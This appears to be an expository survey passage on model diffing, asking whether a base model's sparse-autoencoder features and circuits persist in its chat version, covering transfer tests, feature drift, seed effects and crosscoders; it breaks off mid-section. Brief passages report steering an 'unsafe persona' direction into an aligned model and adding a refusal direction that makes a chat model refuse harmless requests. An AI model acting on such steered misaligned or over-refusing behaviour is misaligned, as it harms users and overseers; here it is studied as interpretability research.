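# Persistence of base-model features and circuits in fine-tuned and chat models

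## Base models, fine-tuning and the tools for comparing them

Developers build chat assistants and reasoning models in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network called a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. This produces a base model. In fine-tuning, or post-training, developers adjust the base model's weights, the billions of numbers set during pretraining, so that the model follows instructions, answers questions, declines some requests or works through a problem at length.

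Many models can be fine-tuned from one base model, and these siblings often serve different products under different names. If most of the base model's internal machinery survives fine-tuning, siblings may share blind spots, kinds of input on which a model makes systematic errors that it doesn't detect. Model diffing is the study of what changed internally between two versions of a model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers had guessed that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes existing abilities, but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

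### From base model to chat or reasoning model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which falls when the model puts high probability on the token that actually followed. Nothing in this loss rewards helpfulness. Given a question, a base model may repeat it, invent further questions or drift into background material, according to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

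Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss but changes the data to pairs of instructions and good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the aim is to please users, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on thousands of human rankings, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct. Reasoning models typically combine SFT on long worked solutions with RL on automatically checked answers, and they write out a thinking trace before they answer.

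The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such family. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage and 50 or 100 billion in a stage for long documents. The team used it to make a reasoning model (Think), a chat model (Instruct) and several RL-Zero models, which were trained with RL directly from the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, base training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to tune the settings.

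The Olmo 3 base model had seen chat-like material before any fine-tuning, because its midtraining data deliberately included instructions and thinking traces. The Instruct and Think models both start from that base and go through the same SFT stage on thinking traces before their training diverges, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes. A feature common to both models could therefore come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

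### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 two papers argued from behaviour alone that post-training changes rather little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 curated prompts and answers, without RL. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training it to be an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people.

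Lin and colleagues compared base and chat models token by token. They let a chat model answer a query, fed the base model the same query plus the answer so far, and recorded where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and within its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted were mostly related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". They also found that a base model with a system prompt and three well-styled examples in its context could match some fine-tuned models.

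The token measure makes the base model look more like the chat model than it is, because the base model predicts each token after seeing the chat model's preceding words. A single shifted "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal, and every token after it may still count as unshifted.

Other critics disputed the claim about knowledge. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that reasoning performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples and that models can acquire new knowledge after pretraining. It calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the stylistic part of alignment and added it to base models, which still scored lower than the aligned models on grade-school mathematics and a test of truthfulness.

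Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) restate the hypothesis in terms of program length: with access to a pretrained model, a short program can perform many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. They found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that achieve strong performance on some tasks. Program length is a good measure of how much information adaptation adds, but a small addition could still change much of the computation inside the network. Checking whether it does requires tools that examine the network's internals.

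### Activations, features and circuits

At each layer, and for each token, a model computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running vector and adds its result back to it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l(x_l),$$

where $g_l$ stands for the layer's own computation (through attention, it can also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens). This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own and is simply the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything earlier layers have written.

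They also note that one could rotate this space, along with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, without changing any prediction. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately pretrained models to use the same coordinates. A base model and its descendants start with the same coordinates, so it makes sense to compare their vectors directly, but how well the coordinates stay aligned should be measured.

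A feature is a concept that the model represents. Researchers usually adopt the working assumption that a feature is a direction in activation space, and that the distance along it gives the concept's strength. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this assumption, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week.

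Individual neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at a time (reviewed in Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

A circuit is a set of model components, with the connections between them, that computes features and acts on them to carry out a particular task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example in which the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher score for "Prize". Researchers rarely claim that a circuit they have found is the smallest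 set of components that can do the task, only that it is sufficient.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover features from activations without anyone naming them in advance. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, an encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers into a much longer list of $M$ latent activities, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

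$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model may use. An SAE can split one feature across several latents or fail to capture it.

The function $\sigma$ and the training penalty keep most latents at zero. Early SAEs set negative values to zero and penalised the sum of the latent activities (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activities, while JumpReLU SAEs zero out any activity below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each latent. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and minimises

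$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_0,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a price $\lambda$ for every active latent.

Three scores recur in this literature. The average number of active latents per token, or L0, measures sparsity. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation:

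$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

It is zero for a perfect reconstruction. The third score measures how much the next-token loss rises when researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and run the remaining layers, which shows whether the part lost in reconstruction affected the model's predictions.

Some papers rescale that rise into "loss recovered", which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an all-zero vector scores 0%. This can make a poor dictionary look good. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 95%, even though a rise of 0.4 means a language model has become seriously less capable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million latents that, when inserted into GPT-4,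 raised the loss to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Good reconstruction and sparsity scores don't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's latents are meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one latent at a time and still have no structure.

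### Patching, steering and KL divergence

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another to test its effect. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then overwrites one activation in the Colosseum run with its saved counterpart. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation alone carries information the model uses to choose the city. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the swap matters. Copying from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. For example, if a component needs two inputs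 at once, restoring either one alone does nothing, but damaging either one breaks the behaviour. When the saved activation comes from a different model, the same procedure tests whether one model can use what the other has computed.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. A common recipe, which *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses, takes the mean activation at layer $l$ over responses that show a trait, subtracts the mean over responses that lack it, and adds the difference back at some strength $\alpha$:

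$$v_l = \bar{a}_l(Y^+) - \bar{a}_l(Y^-), \qquad \tilde{a}_l = a_l + \alpha v_l.$$

The direction can come from a different model than the one it is added to. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) extracts an "unsafe persona" direction from a misaligned model and adds it to a separate, aligned one, testing seven strengths and sweeping across the layers. Such sweeps are routine because results depend heavily on how the vector is built, where it is added and how strongly, a weakness that *VSPO* (2026) notes. A transfer may therefore fail only because the layer was badly chosen.

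KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities $Q$ lie from another's, $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. If $P$ gives two tokens 90% and 10% while $Q$ gives them 50% each, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.51. Unlike a comparison of top-ranked tokens, the divergence also reflects changes in confidence that don't change which token ranks first. Lin and colleagues found that the divergence between base and chat models shrinks as an answer goes on, which is consistent with their view that fine-tuning matters most in the opening words.

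### Four things "persistence" can mean

A statement that a base model's internals persist in its chat version may be any of four claims:

1. The same features exist in both models.
2. Those features fire on the same inputs.
3. The same circuits use them.
4. The same errors result.

A small example shows the difference between claim 1 and claim 2. Suppose a dictionary has two orthogonal unit directions, $a$ and $b$. On some prompt, the base model's activation is $3a$ and the chat model's is $3a + 2b$. The dictionary reconstructs both with zero error, using latent activities $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$, but only $a$ is active in both models. Let $b$ stand for "this request should be declined". The base model may well have that feature, and the dictionary can have learned $b$ from other text where the feature is active in the base model, but on this prompt it is active only in the chat model. Reconstruction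 scores alone cannot detect this kind of feature drift, in which an existing feature changes when it fires but no new feature forms.

How a method defines "the same feature" can implicitly determine which of the two claims a study makes. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its method with an older approach that counts features in different layers as the same if they share a direction. The paper's crosscoder, a dictionary whose latent activations are shared across layers or models, counts features as the same if they fire on the same data. Two studies can therefore both report "shared features" and mean different things.

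Claim 2 does not imply claim 3 either. Suppose both models have $3a$ at layer 10, but fine-tuning has changed a later attention head's weights so that it no longer responds to $a$. A dictionary at layer 10 will show no difference. As Sharkey and colleagues put it, SAEs decompose the activations entering and leaving a network's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. To compare circuits, researchers have to intervene, usually by patching.

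Shared errors are an even less direct sign of shared circuits. Two models fine-tuned from the same base may recall a false fact through the same circuit, but if one has gained an extra component that withholds the answer when confidence is low, only the other will make the error. Unrelated models can also learn the same falsehood from the same web pages. Some shared errors are expected by chance, since two models that each get 30% of a test wrong will both fail on 9% of the items if their mistakes are independent. Only agreement beyond that level, the excess error agreement, needs an explanation, and a common base model is one of several possibilities.

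## Dictionaries trained on a base model and applied to its chat version

If a base model and its chat version represent the same concepts in the same directions, a dictionary learned from one should work on the other. In a transfer test, researchers train an SAE on the base model's activations at some layer, then measure how well it reconstructs the chat model's activations at the same layer. For comparison, they train a second SAE on the chat model. If the base SAE does nearly as well as the chat SAE, that supports claim 1, that the same features exist in both models. Because the test applies the same dictionary to both models, researchers don't have to match latents between dictionaries.

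### Early tests on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

In 2024, one of the first teams to run the test used three small open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first version of Google's Gemma 2B. They trained every SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer, using a large public collection of web pages, books and code. They then inserted each SAE's reconstruction into the chat model and measured the next-token loss on the same kind of text.

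| Chat model | Loss untouched | Loss with chat SAE | Loss with base SAE | Variance explained by chat SAE | Variance explained by base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the base SAE raises the loss by 0.10, only slightly more than the chat SAE's 0.08. But it explains eight points less of the variance in the chat model's activations, even though it uses more active latents per token (126 against 101). On Qwen, the base SAE explains 17 points less variance than the chat SAE but raises the loss less, so much of the variance it misses apparently has little effect on predicting ordinary text.

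The team also tested Mistral on its own answers to about 50 instructions, since chat models are meant for answering instructions rather than predicting ordinary text. The loss was 0.16 without an SAE, 0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE. The base SAE again did nearly as well as the chat SAE, but both roughly tripled the loss. Neither had been trained on chat-formatted text, and this seems to have mattered more than whether the SAE came from the base or the chat model.

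Base SAEs reconstruct activations with extreme norms very badly. All the figures above leave out these activations, which make up less than 1% of tokens and mostly fall on newlines and the marker that opens a text. With them included, the variance explained on Mistral-7B-Instruct falls from 60.9% to 32.2%. Further training of the base SAE on 5 million chat activations raised this to 65.4%, with the extreme tokens still included. The chat SAE, trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, reached about 69%. Since the base SAE adapted with less than 1% of the original training, its dictionary was probably already close to one that fits the chat model.

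Gemma v1 was a much worse failure. Its variance explained was negative, which means the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. Inserting the base SAE gave a loss of 10.12, not far below the 12.45 from replacing the activation with zeros. The team traced this to the weights, which differ much more between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 than between other models and their fine-tuned versions. Transfer therefore depends on how much fine-tuning has changed a particular model, and success on Mistral can't be assumed to hold for all other fine-tuned models.

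A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to narrower fine-tunes and found the same split. The activations of a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of its base model, and the base SAE raised the loss by 0.16 on the fine-tuned model and 0.15 on the base. For a Gemma v1 2B chat model fine-tuned again on Python code, the average similarity with the original base was 0.67, and the base SAE raised the loss by 4.21 on the fine-tuned model and 0.51 on the base.

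The project also tested claim 2, that features fire on the same inputs, by correlating how strongly each of 1,000 latents fired on the same text in the base and fine-tuned models. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, although about a tenth of the Gemma latents scored above 0.8. For Mistral, the base SAE explained 68% of the variance in the base model but 58% in the mathematics model, even though its latents fired almost identically in both. Most of the ten-point drop probably comes from something the dictionary doesn't represent, rather than from latents that changed their behaviour. These measurements all used general text, and a mathematics model could differ more from its base when it is doing mathematics.

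### Separating the text from the model

Moving from a base model on web pages to a chat model in conversation changes both the model and the text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these two changes. They used six base models and their chat versions: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion. For each base model, they trained TopK SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the layers, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. They then measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in three settings: the base model on web text, the base model on chat text, and the chat model on chat text.

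The total rise in FVU splits into two steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{FVU}_{\text{chat model, chat text}} - \text{FVU}_{\text{base model, web text}}
&= \big(\text{FVU}_{\text{base model, chat text}} - \text{FVU}_{\text{base model, web text}}\big) \\
&\quad + \big(\text{FVU}_{\text{chat model, chat text}} - \text{FVU}_{\text{base model, chat text}}\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Changing the text added about 5 points, and then changing the model added another 2 to 3, for a total of 7 to 8. Most of the loss would therefore have occurred without fine-tuning. The Qwen models lost very little from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would mean the base model had already been trained on text similar to chat.

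The loss from changing the model can be larger than two to three points. On Mistral in 2024, changing the model while keeping the text fixed reduced the variance explained by the base SAE by about seven points, from 68.1% to 60.9%. With the mathematics fine-tune, the drop was ten points. Those SAEs had different designs and training data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the share of the loss due to the model varies from case to case.

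Galichin and colleagues also trained chat SAEs, which outperformed the transferred base SAEs by about 9 points despite being trained on only a quarter as many tokens. This comparison again can't separate the two causes, because the chat SAEs were trained on chat text as well as on the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison didn't include one.

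The training text alone can make a large difference. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained all their SAEs on chat models and varied only the text: web documents joined and cut into fixed blocks, dialogues chopped up in the same way, or whole dialogues processed one at a time in the model's chat format. They focused on the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replacing web text with chopped dialogues reduced the reconstruction error on those tokens about thirteenfold, and keeping the dialogues whole nearly halved the remaining error. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model, an automated judge rated 21.1% of latents as showing a clear pattern when the SAE was trained on whole dialogues, compared with 10.2% for chopped dialogues and 7.0% for web text.

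The experiment shows that an SAE trained on web text represents a chat model's special tokens poorly, even when it was trained on that same chat model. This weakness must account for some of the advantage that purpose-built chat SAEs have over transferred ones. Because none of these SAEs came from a base model, the experiment doesn't show that base features are missing from chat models.

Chat activations may also be harder to compress. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares SAEs trained on models before and after alignment, across three architectures. The SAEs trained after alignment took two to three times as many training steps to level off and finished with higher error. If this holds generally, part of a base SAE's shortfall on a chat model would occur with any dictionary of the same size, even one trained on the chat model. The Mistral results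 don't show this effect. Each SAE explained about the same share of its own model's variance, 68.1% for the base version and 69.2% for the chat version.

Researchers already rely on transfer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with documents from its pretraining data. The researchers then used it to analyze conversations with fine-tuned versions of the model. Because dictionaries perform worse on text unlike their training data, such a dictionary is likely to be weakest on concepts that are rare in pretraining documents and common in chat.

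### Transfer at the deepest layer

The tests so far stop well short of the final layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested later layers as well, using the diffusion language model Dream-7B. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masked positions and fills them in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base version of Dream-7B and another on its instruction-tuned version, with identical settings and the same general text. They then inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27.

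Up to layer 23, the two sets of SAEs changed the model's loss by almost the same amount. At layer 27, the deepest, their effects differed, most clearly while the model was responding to instructions, when the base SAE raised the loss far more than the SAE trained on the tuned model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model's deepest representations do not capture directions that matter for following instructions.

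A change there is plausible because the last layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of words, which fine-tuning trains directly. New features could explain the failure, but a shift in the overall scale of the activations could also throw off a base SAE, as tokens with extreme norms did in Mistral. Briefly retraining the base SAE at layer 27 would help distinguish these explanations. Galichin and colleagues tested no layers deeper than about three-quarters of the way through their models, so their results don't show whether base SAEs also fail near the output of ordinary chat models.

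### The case for feature drift

The 2024 team attributed transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. If the chat model's activations barely differ from the base model's, the same dictionary will fit both. Galichin and colleagues think this is only a partial explanation. They also propose feature drift, in which existing features merely fire on different inputs, so the dictionary still works.

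To test it, they ran both models of each pair on the same web text and picked out the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle ones and 12.7% at the late ones (medians across the six models). Similarity can't explain good reconstruction on these tokens, so they computed two further numbers there. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on a chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

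$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\ \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\ x_{\text{base}}\big)}.$$

A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE has captured something specific to the chat model. The intersection ratio measures how far the two sets of active latents overlap:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

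The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 latents are active in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude from the two results that the old dictionary can still describe the chat model's activations but uses different entries to do so, which means existing features must have been reassigned.

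Both numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The explained ratio is an easy test to pass on tokens chosen because the two models disagree on them. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4 of their squared length. An SAE that misses a fifth of the squared length would then score 0.5, which is within the reported range, without being especially good at reconstructing anything chat-specific.

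The overlap figure lacks a baseline. A TopK SAE always picks exactly 100 latents, so a modest change to an activation can replace many of those near the cut-off. To interpret an overlap of 0.3, we would need to know how much overlap remains when a base activation is moved the same distance in a random direction. A more basic problem is that drift and a new feature would both produce low overlap and imperfect reconstruction. If fine-tuning created a direction absent from the dictionary, the SAE would still use 100 latents to approximate the activation as closely as it could, some of them different from before, and would leave part of the activation unexplained.

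The filtered tokens show that claim 2 fails for a noticeable minority of inputs. On ordinary web text without chat formatting, the base and chat models can have quite different sets of latents active on the same word.

### Refusal as a test case

Galichin and colleagues then studied the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that chat models have and base models largely lack. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. If drift explains refusal, latents from the base dictionary should make up that direction, and those latents should be mostly inactive when the base model processes the same requests.

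The researchers ranked the latents of an SAE trained on base Gemma 2 2B by how much more each one fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They made one ranking with the chat model's activations and another with the base model's, then measured how closely a combination of the top latents from each ranking could match the refusal direction. With 64 latents, the chat-selected combination reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 and the base-selected combination 0.34. Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both lists. When the researchers added the chat-selected combination to the chat model's activations, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests. With the base-selected combination, it refused less than 5% of them.

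This is good evidence that base latents are involved in refusal. The best linear combination of 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would have a cosine of only about 0.17 with a given target. The causal result is even less likely to occur by chance.

A cosine of 0.51 between the refusal direction and its approximation from 64 base-model SAE latents is not good evidence that refusal consists only of base features. The squared cosine gives the share of the direction's squared length that the approximation captures, and $0.51^2$ is about 0.26, so nearly three-quarters remains unexplained. The remainder could consist of many weaker base latents, base features that the SAE never learned, or something that fine-tuning created. Galichin and colleagues report that earlier researchers approximated refusal directions with base-model SAEs trained on chat-focused text. This somewhat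 favours the second possibility, because it suggests that the choice of training text determines whether the dictionary includes the relevant latents.

The two lists may also differ for reasons other than training. The target direction was computed from the chat model's activations, which gave an advantage to latents chosen from those same activations. The request formats differed too. The chat model received its usual template, while the base model, which has no template, was given the plain instruction followed by a line break. Some of the 59 latents that differ may be due to the format rather than the training, and running both models on the same format would show how many.

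So drift is part of how this chat model comes to refuse, but these results don't rule out new features. Galichin and colleagues call drift a more complete account of fine-tuning, "though not exhaustive". Searching for new features requires a method that can represent chat-specific latents, and a dictionary trained only on the base model cannot represent them.

### What good reconstruction proves

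The argument that transfer shows shared features assumes that an SAE reconstructs well because it has found the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found it unreliable. The paper shares most of its authors with *Feature Drift*.

Their first experiment used artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. TopK, the design used in *Feature Drift*, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost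 exclusively the most frequent features.

In the refusal case, a feature for "this request should be declined" would fire rarely on web text, so a base SAE could easily miss it even if the base model had it. A dictionary can also score well on a chat model while omitting rare features that strongly affect the model's behaviour.

The second experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues restricted their SAEs by fixing some parts at random values or keeping them close to those values. On Gemma, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. An SAE whose latent directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions explained 79%, and one whose random directions were frozen explained 58%. The version that had to stay near its starting directions also came close to fully trained SAEs on an automated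 interpretability test (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts by changing latents (0.73 against 0.72).

The middle version is less random than it sounds, since a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The completely frozen version is the stricter control. The trained SAE beat it by 27 points, but 58% is still a high score for random directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extends the concern to the language model, showing that SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on a trained transformer.

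A natural next control for transfer tests would be an SAE with frozen random directions, trained on the base model and applied to the chat model. If it also lost only two or three points, successful transfer would show that the two models' activations have a similar overall distribution, but would reveal little about individual features. Galichin and colleagues report no such control. Transfer can fail, as it did completely when the base SAE for Gemma v1 was applied to the chat version, so success does show that fine-tuning left the activations largely where they were. Reconstruction alone supports claim 1 only to that extent.

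### Different seeds, different latents

Another way to compare two models would be to train an SAE on each and count the matching latents, but SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than older designs with an L1 penalty. If a base SAE and a chat SAE shared 30% of their latents, this alone would be no reason to think that the models differed.

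The disagreement between seeds may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent how likely a similar one was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also clustered in regions of activation space that recurred across seeds, so two SAEs can represent the same subspace using different sets of directions.

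Comparing regions is therefore safer than comparing single latents when studying persistence. Galichin and colleagues' finding that 5 of 64 refusal latents overlap concerns single latents in one dictionary. Repeating it with several seeds would show whether the overlap is small because of Gemma alone or partly because of the SAE.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of its counterpart. For one common SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents were shared, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens.

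Loose matching can hide this. At 5 million tokens, two-thirds of those latents had a counterpart in the reference on which both directions agreed, but many of the pairs were only moderately aligned. In one such pair, from another SAE design, one latent responded to medical terms and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Base and chat SAEs often differ in training data as well as seed. In *Feature Drift*, the base SAEs were trained on 2 billion tokens and the chat SAEs on 0.5 billion. Counting matches between such dictionaries would confuse differences in SAE training with differences between the models.

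Better training methods can reduce the problem. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes requiring the dot product of each latent's reading and writing directions to equal 1, which makes SAEs from different seeds more alike. Another option is to start the chat SAE from the base SAE, as the 2024 team did on Mistral, so that each chat latent can be traced to the base latent it started from. A third is to train a crosscoder on both models at once.

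## Dictionaries trained on both models at once

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from two models, so nobody has to match latents afterwards. Researchers run the same text through the base and chat models and take both activations at the same layer. The crosscoder encodes the pair into one list of latent activities, then uses that list to rebuild each activation separately. Every latent therefore has one activity but two directions. In the version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, the activity of latent $i$ and the two reconstructions are

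$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i^{\text{base}}\!\cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_i^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{m} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,m} + b^{m},$$

where $m$ stands for either model and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x^{m} - \hat{x}^{m}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2\big).$$

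The same loss works for three or more models, and researchers have used it to compare a base model with its SFT and RL versions.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions instead of stacking them into one vector and measuring its length. If the chat direction has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the length of the stacked vector. Summing therefore pushes small directions to zero, which makes latents that belong to one model easier to identify.

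The relative decoder norm sorts the latents by comparing the two lengths:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)} + 1\right).$$

A latent's score compares the lengths of its base and chat directions. It is 0 if the latent has no chat direction, 1 if it has no base direction and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues call latents below 0.1 base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those above 0.9 chat-only.

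### The first counts

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three distinct clusters by relative norm. Each model had its own cluster of between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, less than 0.5% of the dictionary, and the cluster shared by both models was far larger.

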